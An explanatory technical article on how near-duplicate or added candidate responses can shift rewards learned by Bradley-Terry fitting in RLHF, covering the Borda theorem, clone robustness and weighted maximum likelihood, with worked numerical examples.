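# How stable is reward learning when candidate responses are added or removed?

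## What does it mean for reward learning to be stable when candidates change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare candidate responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to those comparisons. The reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

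People compare only a few of the many responses a language model could have given. This *candidate set*, the responses to a prompt available for comparing, scoring or choosing, depends partly on chance in sampling. One sample may contain five phrasings of one answer and one phrasing of another, and a second sample may contain the reverse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such counts reflect the sampling and filtering process as much as they reflect human preference. If the learned reward changes with these counts, so will the behaviour of any language model trained on it.

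In learning theory, a learning procedure has *algorithmic stability* if a small change to its training data changes its output only a little. To apply this definition to reward learning, we have to decide what counts as a small change and what counts as the output, and neither is obvious.

### From sampled responses to a trained policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the usual steps in reward learning. Developers sample prompts from an existing collection and use existing models to generate K responses to each prompt. A human annotator ranks the responses, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings by maximum likelihood. Most of the theory uses a smaller unit than a ranking, called a *comparison*, which records that an annotator preferred one response to another for the same prompt.

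Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability of preferring response y to response y′ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that annotators choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. In practice r is itself a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters θ to minimise the logistic loss over all comparisons, with y⁺ for the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other:

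$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

A comparison adds almost nothing to this sum when the preferred response scores far above the other, but it adds a lot when the preferred response scores below the other.

The scores then steer the *policy*, the language model that developers train to produce responses with high reward. In the classical formulation that Halpern and colleagues give, the policy π maximises

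$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where the KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) penalises drift from the starting model. With no limits on the form of the policy, the best one gives each response its old probability times exp(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A change of Δ in the score gap between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by exp(βΔ). When β is large, small errors in the reward become large shifts in behaviour.

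Many training stages in 2026 need no learned reward, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests. Scalar reward models are still used where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe for training an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. In the last stage, the policy answers 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference data, and an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores the answers. The policy's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark rose from 38.6% to 53.0% during this stage.

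The annotators for that reward model never saw the Amazon policy's answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) trained it with only the Bradley-Terry objective, on 26 million preference pairs that they curated from public datasets. Any sampling accidents in those datasets can therefore affect a policy that another company trains more than a year later.

### How many comparisons go with one response

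Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses yields one comparison for every pair, or K(K−1)/2 in total. Each response appears in K−1 of these comparisons, so deleting a response also removes those comparisons.

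| Responses ranked (K) | Comparisons | Lost with one response | Left | Weight of each remaining comparison, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1/6, then 1/3 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 1/15, then 1/10 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 | 1/36, then 1/28 |

The last column comes from the training loss. Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, and Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. So they kept all comparisons from a prompt in one batch and divided their loss by K(K−1)/2. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that this weighting stops prompts with more responses from dominating the training.

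Deleting a response removes data and also gives each remaining comparison more weight, because the prompt's total weight in the loss stays the same. For a prompt with four responses, deleting one reduces the number of comparisons from six to three, so each remaining comparison counts double.

### Four edits to the candidates

"Changing the candidates" can mean at least four different things, and results about one of them often fail to carry over to another.

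The mildest change is to remove a single comparison. In a ranking of four responses, this leaves five of the six comparisons, and all four responses still appear in the data. In a dataset of separate pairs, such as one where a language model writes a new pair of responses each time an annotator is ready to judge, each response appears in only one comparison, so removing that comparison also removes both responses.

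Removing a response together with all its comparisons is a bigger change. The K−1 lost comparisons all involve the same text, so the loss is concentrated in one region of the response space, whereas K−1 random deletions from a large dataset would have little effect. Removing the response also changes the set of alternatives that the other responses compete against.

The added response can also be a near-duplicate of an existing one. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call two responses *approximate clones* if they are very close under some chosen distance and all annotators value them almost equally. Their example is a response with one adjective replaced by a synonym. If such a response is added to a set of four and annotators compare it with all the others, the number of comparisons rises from 6 to 10, but the extra comparisons add little information about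 what people like.

The remaining edit changes the candidates only after the reward model has been trained. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, so adding or removing candidates doesn't change the other scores. If the user takes the highest-scoring of n responses, removing one of the others doesn't change the choice. But scores often go through a further step that depends on the whole group. Chang and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which rates each response against the others sampled for the same prompt. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, their mean is 1 and the best response gets a training signal of +1. If the sample also includes a second copy of the best response, the mean rises to 1.25 and the signal for each copy falls to +0.75, so the policy is updated differently even though the reward model hasn't changed. Some versions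 also divide by the spread of the group, which changes the numbers again.

### What a claim of stability has to specify

A claim that a reward model is stable means little until one knows which datasets count as neighbours, how the outputs are compared, and whether the bound covers the worst case or an average.

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) distinguish deleting a training example from replacing it with a fresh one. If deleting an example never changes the loss at any test point by more than β, a worst-case property called *uniform stability*, then replacing one never changes it by more than 2β, because a replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion. The harder choice in reward learning is what counts as an example, which could be a comparison, a response, the whole ranking for a prompt, or everything one annotator did. Defining a record matters just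 as much for *differential privacy*, a guarantee that a randomised algorithm's output distribution barely depends on any one record.

Stability is harder to define when the reward model influences which data it is trained on. In the first stage of their pipeline, Liu and colleagues test the current reward model on human-verified comparisons. For each comparison the model gets wrong, they retrieve eight similar pairs from an unverified pool. For each one it gets right, they retrieve fewer pairs the more confident it is. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, the team retrains the reward model, and the cycle repeats. Deleting one human-verified comparison at the start could therefore keep up to eight other pairs out of the training set, and every later round would run on a slightly different model. A theorem about deleting one record from a fixed dataset does not cover this case. A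 stability claim about this kind of pipeline would have to specify whether the edit happens before or after curation.

Definitions of stability also differ in which output they compare. Bousquet and Elisseeff compare losses, Procaccia and colleagues compare the scores of individual responses, and *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings. These comparisons can give different results. Stable scores do not guarantee a stable ranking, because two responses with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. A large change in scores can also widen every gap between responses without changing their order. A policy trained on the scores may respond to both changes in order and changes in the gaps.

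Raw scores need particular care because comparisons determine them only up to an added constant. The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 3 for three responses express the same preferences as scores of 5, 6 and 8. The added number may differ from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that it does not affect the ranking within each prompt or the choice of the best of n responses. It also leaves the KL-regularised policy unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

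The choice of zero matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a mixed dataset. The Skywork model gives the preferred responses in one public dataset an average score of 17.06 and those in HH-RLHF an average of −4.23. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these averages, because the scores share no common zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention before reinforcement learning, shifting the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged 0.

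The same freedom can make a reward model look unstable when it is not. Procaccia and colleagues study a fit with a small penalty on squared scores, which selects the equivalent solution whose scores average 0 over the candidate set. Suppose three candidates have scores 1, 0 and −1, and someone adds a copy of the best one. If the gaps between scores stay the same, the four scores must still average 0, so they become 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. Each original response's score falls by 0.25, but no preference changes. Their definition of robustness counts this shift as a change because it compares raw scores before and after the addition. It is safer to compare gaps, or to first subtract the average score over a fixed set of responses that both datasets contain. Near-duplicates can also change the gaps, which is the more serious problem.

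As for the bound, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, give current definitions of both kinds. An estimator θ̂ is worst-case stable with parameter βₙ if

$$\sup_{D \sim D'} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big\|\hat\theta(D;\xi) - \hat\theta(D';\xi)\big\|_2 \le \beta_n$$

where D and D′ are any two datasets of n points that differ in one point, and ξ is the random seed of the training run. No pair of neighbours, however odd, may produce a bigger change. Average-case stability still has to hold for every dataset, but it averages over which point goes missing. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, describe what the weaker version permits: a small fraction of the observations may have a large effect. If one comparison in 10,000 moves a score by a full point and the rest do nothing, the average change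 is 0.0001 and the worst is 1.

Reward data can easily contain such a comparison. Suppose annotators compared A with B many times and C with D many times, but only one annotator ever compared B with C. Only that record links the scores of A and B to those of C and D. Without it, adding any constant to the scores of both A and B would fit the data equally well. A neural reward model would usually fill the gap by generalising from similar text, so the damage in practice is probably smaller, but an average over all comparisons would still hide it.

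Changing the seed ξ can change how a reward model orders responses, even when the candidates stay the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeatedly trained small reward models, of at most 1.7 billion parameters, on unchanged candidates and found that retrains of one configuration ordered 15% to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently. If an experimenter trains once before an edit and once after it, all the changes in pair order could therefore come from retraining rather than the edit. This is why the definition above averages the distance over seeds and why a measurement needs repeated runs.

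### Limited data and a changed mix

A learned reward can change after candidates are added or removed because there was too little data to estimate it precisely, or because the edit changed the reward that fitting would converge to with unlimited data. Knowing this limit helps distinguish the two causes.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work this out. They define the *comparison distribution* as how often each pair of responses appears in the data, regardless of who wins. Write ω for the true probability that annotators prefer y to y′, and P_θ for the probability that the fitted scores imply. Apart from constants that do not affect the fit, the expected Bradley-Terry loss is

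$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with the average running over the comparison distribution. So the fit tries to match the true probability for every pair, and it tries harder for pairs that annotators compare often. If some set of scores matches all of them at once, the weights are irrelevant: the minimum is zero, and the fit recovers the true preferences for every pair that appears in the data. If no set of scores does, the fit settles on a compromise, and the weights decide which one. (When each response has a free score of its own, and annotators judge pairs drawn at random, that compromise ranks responses by *Borda score*, a response's average probability of being preferred to a response drawn from the comparison distribution.)

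*Finite-sample sensitivity* is change in the learned reward that arises because data are limited. If annotators compare responses A and B 100 times and A wins 60, the best-fitting score gap is log(60/40), or 0.405. Removing one of A's wins changes the gap to log(59/40), or 0.389, a drop of 0.017. With 10,000 comparisons and 6,000 wins for A, the gap is again 0.405, but removing one win lowers it by only 0.00017. Collecting a whole new set of judgements would change the gap more, typically by 0.20 with 100 comparisons and 0.02 with 10,000. As the number of comparisons n grows, the effect of removing one win shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the effect of collecting new judgements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

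*Composition sensitivity* is change in the learned reward caused by a change in the mix of candidates. It can remain even with unlimited data, typically when annotators have *heterogeneous preferences*, meaning that their disagreements reflect real differences in what they prefer and not only random error. One set of scores then usually cannot fit the preferences on every pair, so the learned scores are a compromise that changes with the mix.

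Most real edits change both the amount of data and the mix of comparisons. Removing a response from a ranking, for example, takes away K−1 records and also alters the mix, so the before-and-after difference alone is not enough to determine how much each change contributed. Procaccia and colleagues separate the two effects by requiring the reward to stay the same only between two *representative* datasets, one over the old candidate set and one over the enlarged set. A dataset is representative if its observed win rates equal the true ones in the annotator population. When the data are not representative, they argue, one may want the reward to change, because a clone brings additional comparisons and the larger dataset can be valuable in itself.

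Nobody has a perfectly representative dataset, so an experimenter can only approximate one. This can be done by repeating the same edit with increasing numbers of comparisons per pair, averaging over several seeds at each size. As the number of comparisons grows, a finite-sample effect will shrink towards zero, while an effect of the mix will level off above zero.

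## Why can one near-duplicate change the learned reward even with unlimited data?

With unlimited data, a near-duplicate can affect the reward only by changing the mix of comparisons. The effect is easiest to see when every response has its own freely adjustable score, because the learned ranking then matches that of the Borda count, a voting rule known to be sensitive to duplicates.

### The Borda theorem

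Fix a prompt, and let D be the comparison distribution over its responses. Suppose that developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from D. Write P(y ≻ z) for the probability that a random annotator prefers y to z, and count a response against itself as a tie, with probability 1/2. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

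In this notation, the Borda score of y is

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The theorem is that if finite scores r minimise L, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

To prove it, differentiate L with respect to the score of one response y. Each opponent z contributes the difference between the predicted and the true win probability:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

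At the minimum this derivative is zero. Since D(y) is positive, we can divide by it and rearrange:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

So the best scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its true one. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over opponents z, which is the predicted win rate of a response with score t. This function is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher learned score.

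The last step works only because all responses face the same distribution of opponents. If annotators compared y mostly with weak responses, y would have its own version of f, and a high win rate would no longer imply a high score.

The theorem also assumes that finite scores are optimal. If one response wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. Procaccia and colleagues show that, with this penalty, a response's true average win rate equals its predicted average win rate plus a positive multiple of its score. This sum rises with the score, so the learned scores still rank responses by Borda score.

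Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and true win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players. Bradley and Terry, Lester Ford, Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it, all assuming that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. The version above doesn't need that assumption, and is closest to a result in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009).

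Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the theorem to RLHF to study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the labelling criterion. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so even a single annotator could produce conflicting data.

They also tested the theorem in a small simulation where the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. In every judgement, a response *a* below 0.8 has value *a*. From 0.8 upwards, its value is 2*a* in half of the judgements and 0 in the other half. The average value is *a* throughout, so it keeps rising, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score.

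### Three responses and a copy

Suppose annotators rank three responses A, B and C as in the table below. The last two columns show how many places A ranks above B, first with one C in the candidate set and then with a second copy of C ranked next to the first.

| Ranking | Share of annotators | A above B, one C | A above B, two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | +1 | +1 |
| B, A, C | 25% | −1 | −1 |
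| B, C, A | 15% | −2 | −3 |
| C, A, B | 30% | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | +0.05 | −0.10 |

Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. Averaging each response's win rates against the other two gives A 0.575, B 0.55 and C 0.375, so A ranks first.

Now add a copy of C that ties with C and has the same win rates against A and B. Each response has three opponents, two of them versions of C:

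- A: (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.567
- B: (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.60
- C and its copy: (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.417

B has overtaken A, although no annotator's preferences changed. In the first table, 15% of annotators rank C between B and A, so a second C pushes A one place further below B in their rankings. The other 85% don't rank C between the two, so the gap between A and B stays the same in theirs.

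The theorem implies that the learned scores must swap too. It also includes a tie of each response with itself, but this does not affect the order when the weights are equal. The gaps below come from solving the equations for the best scores with unlimited data.

| Copies of C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Learned score of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | +0.41 |
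| 1 | 0.575 | 0.550 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.600 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.558 | 0.650 | −0.33 |
| Limit of many | 0.550 | 0.700 | −0.65 |

More comparisons per pair would not change any of these rows. The reversal also doesn't depend on a majority cycle, in which each response loses to some other by majority vote. Here A wins a majority against B and against C, yet still loses first place.

### When the order flips

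With k copies of C in the set, A's win rates add up to P(A ≻ B) + k·P(A ≻ C), and B's add up to 1 − P(A ≻ B) + k·P(B ≻ C). So A ranks above B exactly when

$$2P(A \succ B) - 1 \;>\; k\,\big[P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C)\big]$$

The left side is A's majority over B in a direct comparison, here 0.20. The bracket is B's advantage over A against C, here 0.15. With one copy of C, the right side is 0.15 and A leads. A second copy raises the right side to 0.30, which puts B ahead. In general, adding a copy when there are already k puts B ahead if A's majority over B is between k times the bracket and k + 1 times the bracket.

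When annotators have strict rankings, the bracket equals the share of annotators who rank B above C above A, minus the share who rank A above C above B. If nobody ranks C between A and B, the bracket is zero, so copying C cannot reverse their order in the learned reward.

The copy does not have to be exact. With one C, A's total exceeds B's by only 0.05, so adding a response reverses the order if B's win rate against it is more than five percentage points higher than A's. For a close paraphrase of C, that difference would be about fifteen points. A completely different response could also reverse the order, but comparisons with it would give developers new information about what people like.

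A new response is not strictly necessary either. If C makes up a share w of the comparison distribution, A leads as long as

$$(1 - w)\big[P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big] \;>\; w\,\big[P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C)\big]$$

which in this example means w below 40%. Showing annotators the same C more often would therefore also put B first.

Copying B instead of C widens A's lead, with average win rates of 0.583 for A and 0.533 for B, so copying a response does not work like giving it extra votes. Someone who wanted B to win would add copies of C, which B beats easily.

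B arguably should win if the candidate set is a fair sample of what the language model writes, because half the model's output is then some version of C, and B is the response most often preferred to the usual output. Halpern and colleagues describe this strength of the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. The argument fails when the candidates come from other language models, as in the public datasets used to train the Skywork reward model.

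### From election clones to approximate clones

The Borda count lacks *independence of clones*, a property Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a given outsider wins, and a clone wins exactly when another member of the group would win after its removal. C and its copy are clones, and removing the copy turns A from a loser into a winner, which violates the first requirement.

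Procaccia and colleagues adapt the property to reward learning by requiring stable scores, and not just a stable winner. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by an embedding (a list of numbers computed from the text), and assume that no annotator's reward changes faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between points. A reward-learning procedure is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every candidate set M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Take any new response x′ within ε of some x in M. Let r be the reward learned from representative data on M, and r′ the reward learned from representative data on M together with x′. Then

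$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(y) - r(y)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every } y \text{ in } M$$

The first condition gives the two near-duplicates nearly equal scores. The second protects the scores of the responses that were already there.

The data need to be representative, with win rates that match the population's, because identical responses can have different observed win rates by chance. If annotators compare C with A 100 times and the copy with A another 100 times, C could easily win 50 times and the copy 40, even though both have a true win rate of 45%.

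Regularised maximum likelihood, the usual fit with a penalty on squared scores, fails the definition. To prove this, Procaccia and colleagues construct a population with three types of annotator, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the total. Each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model but ranks the responses a, b and c differently. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If each response also counts as half a win against itself, the win rates add up to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes the totals to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each version of c.

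By the theorem, adding the copy of c moves the highest learned score from a to b, so the score of a or b must change by some fixed amount. The copy is at distance zero from c, so no choice of ε can reduce this amount, and the definition fails for any δ smaller than it. Adding a constant to all scores could not cause this change, because a would stay ahead of b.

Developers can easily handle exact copies by merging the copies' data before training. Merging does not help with paraphrases, which have slightly different embeddings but affect win rates in almost the same way.

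The two papers differ in whether the distance ε may depend on the candidate set M. Procaccia and colleagues choose ε after fixing M, so a crowded set may need a much smaller distance than a sparse one. Halpern and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, state a stronger version in which one ε must work for all finite candidate sets. The proof that regularised maximum likelihood fails covers both versions, because it uses a copy at distance zero. The proof that a weighted form of maximum likelihood is robust supports only the weaker version, because it sets ε to a constant times δ², and the constant depends on M. It therefore doesn't give developers a single similarity threshold that is safe for every prompt.

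### When the mix of candidates does not matter

If all the judgements follow one shared Bradley-Terry model, near-duplicates stop affecting the learned reward once there is enough data and the reward is fitted without a penalty. One set of scores then matches the true preference probability for every pair, so it remains the best fit whatever the mix of responses, as long as each one appears.

For example, let the shared scores be 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The average win rates against the others are 0.677 for A and 0.500 for B. Adding a copy of C raises them to 0.695 and 0.541, because A and B are now compared with a weak response more often. The predicted win rates rise by the same amounts, so the learned scores stay at 1, 0.5 and 0.

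The earlier example breaks the assumption by a wide margin. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Win rates of 60% and 70% give odds of 3.5 to 1, so A should beat C 78% of the time, but in the example it wins only 55%. Developers with enough comparisons on the same three responses could run this check on real data.

Even if each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, their combined preferences may not fit one. All three annotator types in the proof by Procaccia and colleagues follow such a model, but together they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

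The penalty can make the learned reward depend on duplicates even when everyone shares the same preference. Suppose the true score gap between A and C is 1, and the fit adds 0.05 times the sum of squared scores to a loss with one term per pair. The learned gap is then 0.80. Adding a copy of C raises it to 0.86, because two comparisons now push A's score up against the penalty. This effect shrinks to zero as the penalty does, but the swap between A and B in the earlier example happens even without a penalty.

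### When responses share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set separately, but a real reward model computes all scores from the same parameters, so changing one score usually changes others. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses it has never seen, but it can also break guarantees that hold when scores are set separately.

One such guarantee is *unanimity*: if every annotator prefers y to y′, then y should get the higher score. The Bradley-Terry fit satisfies it when each response's score can be set freely and annotators rank responses without ties. Anyone who prefers y′ to a third response also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that unanimity can fail when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. Training only the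 last layer of a language model and freezing the rest would produce such a reward model.

Their counterexample uses near-duplicates. As *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes it, each response has two features, with a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). One group of annotators values a response at the sum of its features, so it ranks a above b above c. The other group values a response at minus its first feature, so it ranks them in reverse. If the first group makes up 60% of annotators, the best-fitting weights are about 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

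Each response now gets a near-duplicate a tiny distance away, with the duplicate of c at (−ε, 2ε). Both groups value this duplicate at ε and c at 0, so everyone prefers the duplicate. But the weights barely change, because they are fitted mainly to the large, disputed differences between a, b and c. They give the duplicate a score of about −0.27ε, below c's score of 0. This mistake barely increases the loss because the two responses are so close together, and correcting it would require weights that fit the other comparisons worse.

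The duplicate of c has a higher Borda score than c but a lower learned score, so we cannot reliably use the Borda theorem to predict what a model with shared parameters will learn. Sharing parameters also does not remove the original problem. If the points A, B and C do not lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any score gaps between them. An exact copy of C has the same features as C, so the linear fit finds the same best gaps as in the earlier example, and B still overtakes A.

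Hollender and Kraiczy show that the unanimity failure can also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Their example for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 candidates, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A model flexible enough to score every response in a small candidate set independently would behave as the Borda theorem predicts on that set. The linear model also has a frozen embedding, whereas developers often train the embedding together with the last layer, so neither result shows how often a full-size reward model makes this mistake.

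Hollender and Kraiczy recover unanimity for linear rewards under suitable assumptions, in an idealised setting where comparisons point equally often in every direction of feature space and all have the same length. Near-duplicates move a dataset away from that setting because comparisons between them are very short, and their comparisons with other responses repeat directions already in the data.

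## Can reweighting the responses remove the effect of near-duplicates?

A near-duplicate changes the learned reward because it gives one kind of response a larger share of the comparisons. Developers could prevent this by weighting responses so that five phrasings of an answer count about as much as one. Procaccia and colleagues do this with *weighted maximum likelihood*, which keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. They prove that it works when data are plentiful and the measure of distance between responses is suitable, but the only practical evidence is one small simulation.

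### How the weights work

The method needs a *reference space* S, a bounded region of the embedding space that represents all possible responses. The weight w(y) is the probability that y is the nearest candidate to a random point in S, so a response with many close neighbours gets little weight. The weights sum to 1.

Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, and each squared score in the penalty counts in proportion to its own response's weight:

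$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Here λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary fit.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights on a unit square with candidates at three of its corners. They then add a candidate at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1).

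| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new response takes most of the weight that (1, 1) had, and the two together have a weight of 0.42, up from 0.375 for (1, 1) alone. Before the addition, comparing (0, 0) with (1, 1) counted 1.5 times as much as comparing it with (1, 0). Afterwards, comparing (0, 0) with the two near-duplicates counts 1.75 times as much in total. Without weights, this ratio would have doubled from 1 to 2. If the new response were at (0.99, 1), the weighted ratio would rise only to 1.53.

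### Why the learned reward barely moves

Adding a near-duplicate x′ of x changes the loss in three ways, which the proof takes one at a time.

1. Keep the old candidates, but give x the combined new weight of x and x′. If x′ is close enough to x, this hardly changes any weight.
2. Split x into two copies that share this weight and have identical win rates. This leaves the best scores exactly as they were.
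3. Give x′ its own win rates, which differ slightly from those of x.

The second step works because the earlier equation between true and predicted win rates still holds for every candidate x, now with weighted averages:

$$\sum_y w(y)\,P(x \succ y) = \lambda\,r(x) + \sum_y w(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)$$

Two copies with the same win rates satisfy the same equation, so they get the same score. Every other response is then compared against the same total weight at that score as before the split.

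The third step relies on the earlier assumption that each annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a fixed constant K times the distance between the responses (Lipschitz continuity). Since the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, the win rates of two responses at distance ε differ by at most Kε/4. The theorem is that, under this assumption, weighted maximum likelihood is robust to approximate clones in the sense defined earlier.

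The published proof has a small gap. Its third step divides by the smallest weight among the old candidates, but it should divide by the smallest weight among the new ones, which can approach zero as the near-duplicates move together. The theorem still holds because the term λr(x) in the equation above does not contain a weight. A small change in win rates can therefore cause only a small change in a response's score, however little weight the response has.

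In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, splitting C's weight between C and its copy restores the original weighted win rates, so A ranks first again. This works only if the copy is close enough to C, because A led only while C's share of the mix was below 40%. If C were at (1, 1) in the square, its weight would start at 37.5%. A copy at distance 0.1 would raise the pair's combined weight to 42% and put B first, while a copy at distance 0.01 would raise it only to 38%, so A would stay first.

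### The "Describe Paris" case study

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. It also played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
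| 30% | art | food | romance |

For each of the 1,000 comparisons in the first dataset, the model wrote two new descriptions on randomly drawn topics and then chose between them as a randomly drawn annotator. The second dataset had the same size and annotator types but added a fourth topic, "restaurants", as a near-duplicate of food.

The team converted each description into an embedding with 1,500 coordinates and trained small neural networks to score the embeddings, averaging the results over 20 runs. With ordinary maximum likelihood, romance had the highest average score on the original dataset, but art ranked first after the team added restaurants. With weighted maximum likelihood, the average scores stayed roughly the same and romance remained first.

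The Borda scores predict the result of the ordinary fit. If annotators always choose the topic they like more, the average win rates in the original dataset are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. Adding restaurants changes them to 0.50 for romance, 0.55 for art and 0.475 for each of the two food topics. The study shows that a neural reward model with shared parameters can reproduce the reversal, and that weights can prevent it in this case.

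The result may still be partly due to chance, because the 20 runs seem to repeat only the training, not the collection of comparisons. Romance's expected lead over art in the original dataset is 0.033, with a standard error of about 0.025 for 1,000 comparisons, so a new sample could quite easily have put art first without any near-duplicates.

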